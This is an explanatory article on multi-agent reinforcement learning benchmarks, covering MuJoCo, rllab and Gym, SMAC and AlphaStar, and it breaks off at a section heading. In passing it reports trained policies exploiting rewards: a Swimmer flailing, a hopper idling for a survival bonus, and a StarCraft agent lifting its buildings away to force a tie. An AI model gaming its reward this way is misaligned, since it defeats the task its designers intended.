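# Standard benchmarks in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what MuJoCo and StarCraft II supplied, and what driving interaction would need

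## What is a standard benchmark, and who said multi-agent learning lacks one?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) involves two or more agents that learn or act in the same world, as drivers on a road or players in a team do. A standard benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which many research groups report scores, so that readers can compare their results. Single-agent research gained several in the 2010s. Two of the best known are the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games, and a family of simulated robots that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. In 2019 and 2020, two groups of researchers wrote that multi-agent work, or some part of it, had no equivalent, though their claims were narrower than they may sound.

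### One agent, then several

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind a toolkit that much of the field adopted, describes a simple loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The steps form episodes, each starting from a random initial state and running until the environment reaches an end state. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward per episode. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions.

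The total reward from step $t$ onwards is the *return*. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 250 steps away counts for about 8% of an immediate one.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses the usual model of several agents in the same world, the stochastic game. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions and its own reward function $R_i$. All agents choose at the same moment, without seeing one another's choices, and the next state and every reward depend on the *joint action*, the combination of all their choices. With ten actions each, $N$ agents have $10^N$ joint actions. An agent's best action can also change as the other agents learn. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best reply to an opponent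 who always plays rock, but only until that opponent learns a better move.

The rewards determine the kind of task. In a cooperative task, all agents share one reward. In a purely competitive task, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a *general-sum* game, the agents have separate rewards that neither coincide nor simply oppose each other. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (2024) contains an example in which one car on a main road meets another that must merge from a side road. Both lose if they collide, so they have reason to make room, but whichever crosses the finish line first gets a bonus.

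For cooperative tasks the standard model is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In words: a team shares one reward, each member sees only part of the situation, and each must act on what it has seen itself. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as a tuple:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

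Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of world states and $A_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. $T$ gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted. $R$ is the reward, $O_i$ the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ the probability of each combination of observations. $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ the discount factor, and a task normally needs only one of them. The task is cooperative because all the agents share the reward $R$, and decentralised because each agent has its own observation set $O_i$.

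Because a single observation may not reveal the state, an agent generally needs to remember its history, which makes the number of possible policies grow very quickly. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and five steps to play has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, about four billion, and a pair of such agents has the square of that number. Searching for the best policy is therefore infeasible in tasks of realistic size. Researchers judge methods by experiment instead, so their conclusions depend heavily on which experiments they run.

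Most methods make the problem easier with *centralised training and decentralised execution*. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information in the simulator, including the true state and what the other agents see. After training, each policy acts on its own history alone. The idea came from planning research, and Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. Two methods can therefore both carry the label even though one learns from far more information than the other, so a fair comparison requires the benchmark to specify what information may be used in training.

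### Simulator, environment, suite and protocol

MARL vocabulary is unsettled. Maisonhaute and colleagues found that the abbreviation JAL means control by a single central learner in one paper and agents that consider the joint action but keep their autonomy in another. People also use the word "benchmark" for four things that serve different purposes.

A *simulator* is a program that computes what happens next in a simulated world. An *environment* is a simulator plus one task, which specifies what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what earns reward. The software design in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) separates the two by placing an environment core, which handles actions, observations and rewards, on top of a simulator. MuJoCo is a simulator. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the successor to OpenAI Gym, describes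 eleven robot-control environments that run on MuJoCo.

Small choices at the environment level can change what an agent learns, even when the physics stays the same. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode ends at the finish line, a car that would crash a second later loses no reward. If a time limit cuts the episode off there instead, the learning method estimates the rewards that would have followed, so the car learns to cross the line in a state from which it could keep racing. Because such choices matter, Brockman and colleagues gave every environment a version number and promised to raise it whenever the environment's behaviour changed. CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1, so that nobody would compare scores across the two.

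A *benchmark suite* is a fixed, versioned set of environments on which many groups report comparable scores. A common programming interface alone does not make a suite. For example, PettingZoo puts many multi-agent environments behind one interface, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this standardises only the interface and provides no scientific guarantees.

The *evaluation protocol* is the set of rules for running and reporting the test: how much training each method gets, how many seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and test episodes are used, and which statistics are reported. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) proposes a protocol as a contribution separate from the tasks. Changing the training budget alone can reverse a result. Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy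 (2026) report that in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, a new team-combat benchmark, their strongest learned baseline lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million game steps but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million.

A single driving problem illustrates all four layers. Two streams of cars enter a shared stretch of road from opposite sides, and some drivers must weave across one another to reach the opposite side before the road splits. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) calls this the double merge. Its cars begin preparing 300 metres before a 100-metre merge area, drive at about 16 metres a second and make ten decisions a second, so an episode lasts roughly 250 steps. *SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020), which presents a driving simulation platform of the same name, uses the same scenario.

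| Layer | What it fixes | Double merge, 2016 | Double merge, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How the cars move and interact | Proprietary software | Open-source platform, with background traffic from the traffic simulator SUMO |
| Environment | What a car observes, can do and earns | Observes every car within 100 m; chooses a target speed, a lateral position and whom to give way to; reward for merging smoothly without disrupting others | Observes up to eight neighbours and an overhead image; chooses between keeping lane, slowing down, turning left and turning right; reward is a weighted sum covering its own state, its interactions and traffic events |
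| Suite | Which tasks count | This scenario only | Double merge, two-way traffic and a four-way junction |
| Protocol | How to run and report the test | Videos, no comparison with other methods | Collision and completion rates over 10 episodes, with and without background traffic |

The two versions share little beyond a name and a road layout, so scores from them would not be comparable. The 2016 version produced no scores. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said that, because the software and data were proprietary, readers should take it as "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment".

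The 2020 results also show why a suite needs more than one task. With background traffic in the double merge, cars that learned independently with PPO, a standard algorithm, completed 98% of their missions, against 80% for MADDPG, which uses centralised training. At the junction, MADDPG did better, with 70% against 45%. A paper that tested only the double merge would therefore have favoured PPO. Ten episodes are too few to rank the algorithms reliably, so the exact gaps deserve little trust.

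The road layout also doesn't determine whether the double merge is cooperative. The task is a Dec-POMDP if the environment rewards every car for the total number of successful merges and each car sees only its surroundings, but a general-sum game if each car is rewarded for reaching its own exit.

### The complaints of 2019 and 2020

In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (February 2019) wrote that the Arcade Learning Environment and MuJoCo had let single-agent research move beyond toy problems, but that "there is no comparable benchmark for cooperative multi-agent RL". As a result, they wrote, "most papers in this field use one-off toy problems", which made real progress hard to measure. In their introduction, they added that such environments can be "overly simple or tuned to the proposed algorithms". To fill the gap, they introduced SMAC, a set of small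 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose cooperative tasks partly because such tasks are easier to evaluate than general-sum games, where somebody must first decide which opponents to test against. They mention self-driving cars among their motivations, but a shared-reward benchmark can serve as the standard for driving only if the cars on the road share a reward.

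In October 2020, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the research community "still lacks standard benchmarking suites" that represent autonomous driving realistically and are comparable to MuJoCo, which brought physics simulation to reinforcement learning, and StarCraft II, which brought large-scale games to multi-agent research. As a result, they said, researchers published papers with "ad-hoc, one-off small scale simulations" that were typically limited to a single task, unmaintained and not reusable.

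Zhou and colleagues' complaint is about driving. It cannot support the claim that MARL as a whole had no benchmark in 2020, because they present StarCraft II as something multi-agent research already had. For the game, they cite *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a general learning environment for it. They do not cite SMAC there, although it had been out for twenty months and they cite it elsewhere for its software library. Vinyals and colleagues call the game multi-agent at two levels, since players compete with one another and each player's hundreds of units have to work together. In their own experiments, however, a single learner issued the orders for a whole side. The 2019 authors wanted a benchmark for teams of separate agents, while Zhou and colleagues admired the scale of the game.

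The references to MuJoCo are loose too. Samvelyan and colleagues list it among "standard environments", while Zhou and colleagues cite the 2012 paper on the physics engine itself. Using the same engine doesn't by itself make scores comparable. Both groups evidently envied the habit of testing on the same tasks built on top of it.

Neither introduction backs its charge with a count of one-off papers, and both papers were presenting their own remedy, which gives authors a reason to overstate the gap. A 2019 version of *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) offers contrary evidence, listing nine open multi-agent simulators and benchmarks, among them the card game Hanabi, the Bomberman-like Pommerman and SMAC itself. Samvelyan and colleagues knew of several earlier testbeds but objected that they were too simple or demanded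 too little coordination, and Zhou and colleagues named driving simulators that they considered excellent. Their complaint was that no demanding set of tasks had come into common use. The list of nine does little to refute this, since nine young benchmarks with a few users each would leave results as scattered as before. The 2016 double merge also fits the driving complaint, since it was a single task on software that no outsider could run.

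Both complaints describe the field as it was when they were written, and many more benchmarks have appeared since. In October 2026 Hawili and colleagues compared sixteen multi-agent benchmarks and games feature by feature. They still found results hard to compare, and none of the sixteen set aside separate maps for the final test. A shortage of benchmarks is evidently a different problem from a shortage of comparable results. Both complaints took MuJoCo as their model, so it is the natural place to check how much solving the first problem helps solve the second.

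## How did MuJoCo become the shared test for simulated robot control?

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, began as a physics engine for model-based control, in which a controller uses a simulation of the robot to work out how it should move (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012). Other researchers added the tasks and scores that made it a benchmark, mostly from 2016 onwards.

### What the engine computes

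A simulator can store the position of every body part separately and then add forces that hold the parts together. MuJoCo stores the joints instead. A knee is a single angle, so the shin cannot drift away from the thigh. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its manual on the mathematics, gives the equation of motion as

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{\mathsf T} f$$

This is Newton's second law for a jointed body. $\dot v$ is the acceleration of the joints and $M$ is their inertia. The term $c$ covers gravity and the effects of rotation, $\tau$ covers the forces from motors and other outside sources, and $f$ covers the forces that arise at contacts and joint limits. The matrix $J^{\mathsf T}$ converts $f$ into forces on the joints. Once the engine has computed $f$, it solves for $\dot v$ and advances the robot's state by a small time step.

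The hard part is finding $f$. In a *hard* contact model, a foot landing on a floor never sinks in, and the floor pushes on it only while they touch. With friction, solving such a model exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case, and many engines use poorly documented shortcuts. A simpler model treats the floor as a damped spring. The force then depends only on the foot's position and velocity, not on what the motors are doing at that moment. Each step therefore introduces an error that later steps must correct, and the simulation can become unstable.

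Todorov and colleagues avoided springs in 2012 with a method called velocity-stepping. The present engine uses *soft* contacts, which let bodies sink into each other slightly, and finds the forces by solving an optimisation problem:

$$f = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Omega}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^{\mathsf T}(A+R)\lambda + \lambda^{\mathsf T}(a^{u}-a^{r})$$

The set $\Omega$ contains the forces that physics allows: a floor can push but not pull, and friction cannot exceed a limit that depends on how hard the surfaces press together. $A$ describes how much a force at a contact accelerates that contact. $a^u$ is the acceleration the contact would have if no contact force acted, motors included, and $a^r$ is the acceleration that would gently undo the overlap. $R$ is a positive term that provides the softness. If the limits in $\Omega$ play no role, the solution satisfies

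$$A f + a^{u} = a^{r} - R f$$

The left side is the contact's actual acceleration, and the right side is the desired acceleration minus a softening term that grows with the force. The contact would be hard if $R$ were zero, but MuJoCo does not allow that.

The problem is convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, so a solver that keeps going downhill cannot settle on a wrong answer. For typical robots, the developers found that ten passes of a simple solver gave forces practically indistinguishable from the exact optimum. One side effect of softness is that an object must lift a little before it starts to slide. The developers reply that real materials deform too, and that engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft. The engine also assumes that every surface recovers its shape before the next contact, which is not true of a sponge.

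Simulation speed matters far more for learning than for watching a robot on a screen. A learning algorithm may need millions of trial-and-error steps before a simulated robot runs well, and researchers repeat the whole training for every random seed.

### One task in detail

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged running robot that can only move forwards, backwards, up and down, and tip over. The details here are for version 5 and come from the *Half Cheetah* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium.

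At each step the policy receives 17 numbers. Eight are positions: the robot's height, its tilt and six joint angles. The other nine are velocities, including the forward speed. The environment withholds the distance covered so far, which encourages a policy that runs the same way everywhere on the track. The policy answers with six torques between −1 and 1, for the thigh, shin and foot of each leg. The engine then simulates five steps of 0.01 seconds, and the environment pays out

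$$r = \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{0.05} - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the robot's forward position and $a$ the six torques. The first term is speed in metres per second. The second is a charge for effort and can never exceed 0.6. Each episode starts from a slightly randomised pose and lasts exactly 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, whatever happens to the robot. A return of 5,000 therefore means an average speed between 5 and 5.6 metres per second.

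In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot on the same engine, an episode ends early if the body drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, according to the Farama Foundation. The robot also earns a bonus for every step it survives. A cheetah that lands on its back can keep earning reward by scraping forward, while a fallen hopper earns nothing more. Hopper therefore penalizes risky experiments much more severely, and this affects which algorithms do well.

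### From engine to benchmark

In 2015, researchers still had to assemble their own tests. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm DDPG and reported that it solved more than twenty simulated physics tasks. Its co-authors included Erez and Tassa, two of MuJoCo's three creators. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) said that progress was hard to measure because of the "lack of a commonly adopted benchmark". Multi-agent researchers would make much the same complaint three years later.

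The benchmark released with the rllab code library had 31 tasks. Five were classics such as balancing a pole on a cart, and seven required a robot to run, hop or swim. Fifteen more made the classics harder by hiding velocities, adding noise and delay, or changing the physics between episodes. In the last four, a robot had to find its way through a maze or gather food while controlling its legs. MuJoCo simulated the harder robots, and a free two-dimensional engine simulated the simplest tasks.

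Duan and colleagues ran eight learning algorithms with five random seeds each. Each run on the robot tasks lasted 500 rounds of 50,000 simulation steps, or 25 million steps in all. They scored each algorithm by its average return over all of training, which favored fast learners over slow ones that ended up equally good. They tuned the settings of most algorithms on two tasks in each category, but used the published settings for DDPG.

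TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy, and a closely related method did best on most tasks. DDPG, which reuses stored experience, had the highest score on Half-Cheetah, at 2,149 against TRPO's 1,914, but scored only 267 on Hopper, where TRPO scored 1,183. The best method depended on the task, as with the double merge. In the mazes, every algorithm that ran to completion scored zero.

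OpenAI Gym appeared in the same year with its own versions of the MuJoCo robots, which used the common interface and version numbers that Brockman and colleagues had designed. Gym's tasks, rather than rllab's, became the usual reference. The two sets look alike, but their scores are not comparable. In rllab, a Half-Cheetah episode lasted 500 steps, the policy received 20 observations, and the penalty for effort had half the weight it now has in Gymnasium. Before that penalty, a cheetah running at 5 metres per second would score about 2,500 points in rllab and about 5,000 in today's Gymnasium.

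In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) called the Gym robots the "de-facto benchmark" and tried to improve on them. They gave every task a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and fixed the episode at 1,000 steps, so every return falls between 0 and 1,000. In Gym, a good swimmer earns a few hundred points and a good hopper about 3,000, so an average over tasks mostly reflects the hopper. A common scale makes averages more meaningful, although 500 points in a hard task may still be a greater achievement than 900 in an easy one. The researchers also ran learning agents on the tasks while designing them, to catch unstable physics and unintended ways to score.

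Nobody seems to have counted the papers that used these tasks. In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the maintainers at the Farama Foundation estimate "hundreds if not thousands", which is too imprecise to support any claim about growth or market share.

MuJoCo was closed-source throughout this period. The old website, *mujoco.org*, offered MuJoCo 2.0, released in October 2018, under a commercial licence, and users needed an activation key. Duan and colleagues published their own code but thanked Todorov and Tassa for providing the simulator, so a reader who wanted to check their robot results needed a copy too. OpenAI offered a free alternative, Roboschool, but later abandoned it, as SLM Lab's *Changelog* notes. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and released the full source code in May 2022. Free access made results easier to check, but it cannot explain why researchers adopted MuJoCo,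 because its tasks had already been the usual reference for years. Ready-made tasks, working baseline code and a convenient interface are a better explanation.

### What shared tasks did not cure

Two related studies from 2017 tested how reliable scores on these tasks were. In the first, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) collected published TRPO results on Half-Cheetah. The best average return was 4,734 in one paper, 2,889 in another and 4,855 in a third source. The algorithm and robot had the same names in all three, but training lasted about 30,000, 10,000 and 12,500 episodes respectively, and the settings differed.

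Islam and colleagues then removed those differences. They ran TRPO ten times, changing only the seed, and randomly split the runs into two groups of five. On Half-Cheetah the two groups' average learning curves differed significantly, as if they came from different algorithms ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$). On Hopper the difference was not significant ($p = 0.18$). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the same $t$ and $p$ for Half-Cheetah, so it evidently describes the same experiment rather than a replication.

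The experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do, because it tested only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. Still, five was a high number at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three implementations of TRPO, using the same settings and the same small network, and trained for two million steps with five seeds. On Half-Cheetah the original code scored 1,939, the rllab version 834 and OpenAI's version 205. On Hopper the order changed, with OpenAI's version scoring 2,828, the original code 2,674 and the rllab version 1,303. An author could therefore have made a new method look better by comparing it with a weak implementation of its competitor, whether deliberately or unknowingly.

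The choice of network affected scores as much as the code did. PPO scored 2,201 on Half-Cheetah with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300, so the larger network learned to run backwards or waste effort. The authors suggest that a larger network may need other settings changed as well. Giving every method the same network may look fair but still favour the methods that suit that network.

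Their comparison of four algorithms on four Gym robots shows how much the choice of task matters. Each cell gives the mean return, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets. ACKTR is another policy-learning method of the period.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-v1 | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) |
| Hopper-v1 | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
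| Walker2d-v1 | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) |
| Swimmer-v1 | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 214 (141–287) | 107 (101–118) |

TRPO has the highest mean on three robots and the lowest on the fourth. Many of the intervals overlap, so even this table does not fully rank the algorithms. On Walker2d, ACKTR's lead of about 700 points over DDPG is not statistically significant ($p = 0.33$).

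The returns also don't always show what the robots do. Henderson and colleagues found that Swimmer can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, without really swimming. DDPG's hopper learned to stay upright until time ran out and collected a survival bonus of about 1,000 points. They therefore asked authors to show videos of their trained policies as well as scores.

Very simple methods posed a further challenge. A linear policy multiplies each observation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For HalfCheetah, a linear policy needs 102 weights, 17 for each of six torques, while a network with two layers of 64 units has about 5,700. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies on the Gym robots that performed competitively with deep networks. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple Random Search Provides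 a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the training as well. Their method nudges all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, tests the policy each time, and moves the weights towards whichever did better. It matched the leading deep methods on the MuJoCo running tasks.

Two years earlier, Duan and colleagues had found that a similar kind of random search did well on pole balancing but scored only 63 on Hopper. But they had searched over the weights of a deep network, which has far more weights than a linear policy. A high score on these robots was therefore weak evidence that a task needed deep learning or that a new algorithm's complexity was justified. The result is less informative about tasks where the input is a camera image, since receiving 17 well-chosen numbers instead makes the problem much easier for a linear policy.

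These findings describe the algorithms, code and habits of 2017 and 2018. Islam and colleagues asked authors to average more than five runs, state how many they used, and publish every setting. Henderson and colleagues added that authors should release their code, check that their baselines match the originally published scores, and test whether differences are significant. Practice improved only gradually, and *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) still found that implementations varied widely and relied on different hand-made tricks. Full protocols for seeds and statistics, such as the one Gorsane and colleagues proposed for cooperative teams, came later.

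### Which versions people use now, and whether old scores still count

As of 2026, Gymnasium recommends version 5 of its MuJoCo tasks and keeps versions 2 to 4 for reproducing older work, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. Gymnasium has dropped version 1, which both 2017 studies used.

Version 5 corrected years-old errors. One two-legged robot's right foot had less than half the friction of its left. Some robots were still rewarded for being healthy after they fell, and a penalty for contact forces was always zero. The Farama Foundation warns that some of these corrections affect performance. Where the reward or the body changed, a higher score may reflect the correction rather than a better algorithm. For HalfCheetah, the foundation lists mainly changes to the software interface, so scores from versions 4 and 5 should be close.

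Results on the same version of a task may not be comparable, because the physics engine changes too. In versions 2 and 3 of Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the policy received 111 observations. Users on GitHub found that 84 of these were always zero with a newer version of MuJoCo, and traced the problem to MuJoCo 2.0, which had stopped computing contact forces by default. Two groups could therefore both report results on Ant-v2 when one group's policy was missing three quarters of its inputs. The error may not have affected all algorithms equally, so it could have changed which one looked better. The Farama Foundation now advises anyone who uses contact forces in versions 2 and 3 to run them with the older software.

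The engine is still changing. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.8.0 (April 2026) turned on a new contact-handling method by default, and version 3.11.0 (July 2026) changed the motion of freely spinning objects. Such changes probably have little effect on a simulated cheetah on flat ground, but they are a good reason to report the engine version along with the task version.

The larger shift is to graphics processors, which simulate thousands of robots at once. MJX, a version of MuJoCo for these processors, can run millions of steps per second, according to PyUp's copy of the release notes, though its first release lacked some of the engine's features. MuJoCo Warp followed with an official release in February 2026. yuvaltassa's announcement, *MuJoCo 3.5*, describes it as a reimplementation for NVIDIA's chips, maintained jointly by NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. Robotics researchers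 can also use mjlab, a training framework built on MuJoCo Warp and first released in January 2026.

Simulation this fast also changes how methods are evaluated. At a million steps per second, the two million steps that Henderson and colleagues allowed each run would take two seconds to simulate. A method that wins when trained for billions of steps may be a poor choice for a real robot, which cannot practise for that long, so scores should be reported with the number of training steps. With any simulator, the safest way to compare a new method with an old one is to rerun the old one on the same task version and engine, with the same number of training steps.

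The original robots have lost much of their value as a test of new algorithms. The Farama Foundation says that TD3 and SAC, two algorithms from 2018, can solve even the most complex of them. It also says that the robot models date from about 2012 and do not resemble real machines. Version 5 therefore lets users load models of actual robots. The old models are still useful for quickly checking that an algorithm works, and they also have multi-agent versions. In one, which the Farama Foundation maintains and which is now built on the version 5 task, several agents together control the joints of a cheetah.

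## What did StarCraft II give multi-agent research?

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game from Blizzard Entertainment that researchers have used for two different problems. In the first, a program plays the full game and commands a whole army, which led to a celebrated result against human players. In the second, called SMAC, the army fights a short battle and each soldier is a separate learning agent. SMAC became the usual test for cooperative MARL.

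### The full game

In a standard match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, put up buildings, raise an army and try to destroy everything the opponent has built. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Players see only the areas near their own units, so an early decision may turn out to be wrong much later, when the armies meet.

The learning environment that Vinyals and colleagues released with Blizzard in 2017 includes a Linux version of the game, a programming interface and a Python library called PySC2. An agent receives a stack of coarse grids showing features such as terrain height, unit type and health. It acts through about 300 functions modelled on a human player's mouse and keyboard, such as drawing a box around some units or clicking on a destination. It has around $10^8$ possible actions at each step, counting every place it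 could click. Its reward is either the result of the match (+1, 0 or −1) or the game's own running score.

Vinyals and colleagues saw an advantage in using a commercial game, because its makers designed it to be hard for people, so researchers cannot tune it to suit their own algorithms. This partly answers the complaint about one-off environments, although researchers still choose the map, the opponent and the reward.

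The release also had seven mini-games that isolate parts of the game. In one, two soldiers pick up scattered minerals. The best network averaged 104 points, against 177 for a professional-level player. In the mini-game closest to the full game, where the player builds up a base to train soldiers, the professional-level player scored 133 and the best network scored 6. The networks' scores overstate their typical performance, because each is the best of 100 runs with different settings.

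In the full game, none of the agents won a match against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful one learned to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of reach until the match hit the 30-minute limit and counted as a tie. Agents trained on the running score mostly left their workers mining and built nothing.

### AlphaStar and its league

Two years later, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) described AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the full game better than almost any human. A single network controls all of the player's units and buildings. At each step it chooses an action, the units to perform it, a target and when to act next, from about $10^{26}$ possible combinations. The units have no policies of their own, so they are not a team of agents in the Dec-POMDP sense.

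The multi-agent part was the training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, and then improved by playing against a league of other programs. Simple self-play, in which a policy practises against its latest version, can go round in circles: strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The league therefore kept frozen copies of earlier players. It chose an opponent $B$ for a learner $A$ with probability

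$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

Suppose $p$ is 2. An opponent that $A$ beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so $A$ meets the first 25 times as often. $A$ never meets opponents it always beats.

The league also included agents trained to expose weaknesses. Alongside three main agents, one for each playable race, it had three "main exploiters", which trained only against the main agents, and six "league exploiters", which searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' internal rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

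DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Blizzard's online matchmaking service under anonymous accounts, with a limited camera view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It placed above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. A version trained only by imitation placed above 84%. Because opponents did not know whom they were playing, the test did not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and studied its habits.

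AlphaStar was a major achievement, but it would make a poor benchmark. Few groups could have repeated the training, which took 12 learners, each with 32 of Google's specialised processors and 16,000 simultaneous matches, for 44 days. The final rating also depended on who was playing online and on the version of the game at the time, so nobody could have repeated the test exactly.

### SMAC: every soldier is an agent

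Samvelyan and colleagues built SMAC on the StarCraft II engine but left out bases and resources, keeping only *micromanagement*, the control of individual units in battle. SMAC uses a second interface from the 2017 release, which lists the visible units and accepts orders for each one, making it the natural choice for a team of separate agents. Vinyals and colleagues had not trained on this interface, and considered it cheating in comparisons with humans because it is more informative and precise than a screen and mouse.

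The conference version of the paper has 22 scenarios, and the later list has 14. The two armies are equal in some scenarios, the enemy has extra units in others, and a few require a particular trick, such as using six units to block a narrow passage against 24 attackers.

Each agent sees only the position, health, shield and type of units within a distance of nine from its own soldier. A teammate outside that range looks the same as a dead one. The full state of the battle is available only during training. An agent can attack only enemies within a distance of six, so it has to approach before it can fire.

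A living agent can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy, and a dead one can only do nothing. Including doing nothing, that makes six actions plus one for each enemy, so there are 7 against a single enemy and 70 against 64. Healers choose a teammate to heal instead of an enemy to attack. Samvelyan and colleagues also switched off the units' automatic counterattacks so that the agents would have to learn to fight back.

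*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) described the enemy as the game's built-in AI at its "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) found that the level made no difference. In tests of several levels on three scenarios, with a fixed seed and agents that acted at random, the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player changed nothing either, because the enemy units follow an order in the map file to march to a set point and attack whatever they meet. Critics have asked how much coordination such predictable battles require, and successors such as *SMACv2* (2022) vary them.

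All the agents share one reward. At each step it is

$$r_t = 20 \cdot \frac{d_t + 10\,k_t + 200\,w_t}{H + 10\,n + 200}$$

where $d_t$ is the damage done in that step, $k_t$ the number of enemies killed, and $w_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the total health and shields of the $n$ enemies. A complete victory therefore earns about 20 points.

The return can be misleading, though. In the scenario with ten Marines against eleven, each Marine has 45 health points, so the denominator is $495 + 110 + 200 = 805$. A team that kills ten enemies and then loses to the last one in every battle earns $20 \times 550 / 805$, or nearly 14 points out of 20, per battle without ever winning. The official score is therefore the *win rate*, the percentage of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out.

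### Three Stalkers against five Zealots

In the scenario 3s_vs_5z, the agents have to learn to defeat five Zealots with three Stalkers. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots fight at close range and are especially effective against Stalkers. Each Stalker has 11 actions, so the team has 1,331 joint actions at every step.

The Zealots advance as soon as the battle starts. If each Stalker shoots at a different one, they wound three without killing any. A wounded Zealot still strikes at full strength, and its shield recharges if nobody hits it for a while. The Stalkers do better with *focus fire*, all shooting at the same Zealot until it dies and then moving on to the next. They should also avoid wasting shots on a Zealot that is about to die anyway. They cannot communicate to agree on a target, and in the original experiments they could not observe one another's last actions. Each has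 to work out the target from what it sees, or learn a habit that its teammates share.

Focus fire alone doesn't win every scenario. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a hand-written rule in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies, even if some members cannot see it. The rule won 90% of battles with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, but none in 3s_vs_5z.

Here the Stalkers also have to *kite*, which means shooting, retreating while the weapon reloads, and shooting again before the Zealots catch up. This goes on for at least 100 steps, so the bonus for winning comes long after most of the moves that earned it. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network that retains information from earlier steps to learn kiting well, probably because an agent's observation does not include how long its weapon needs to reload.

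### The first comparison of algorithms

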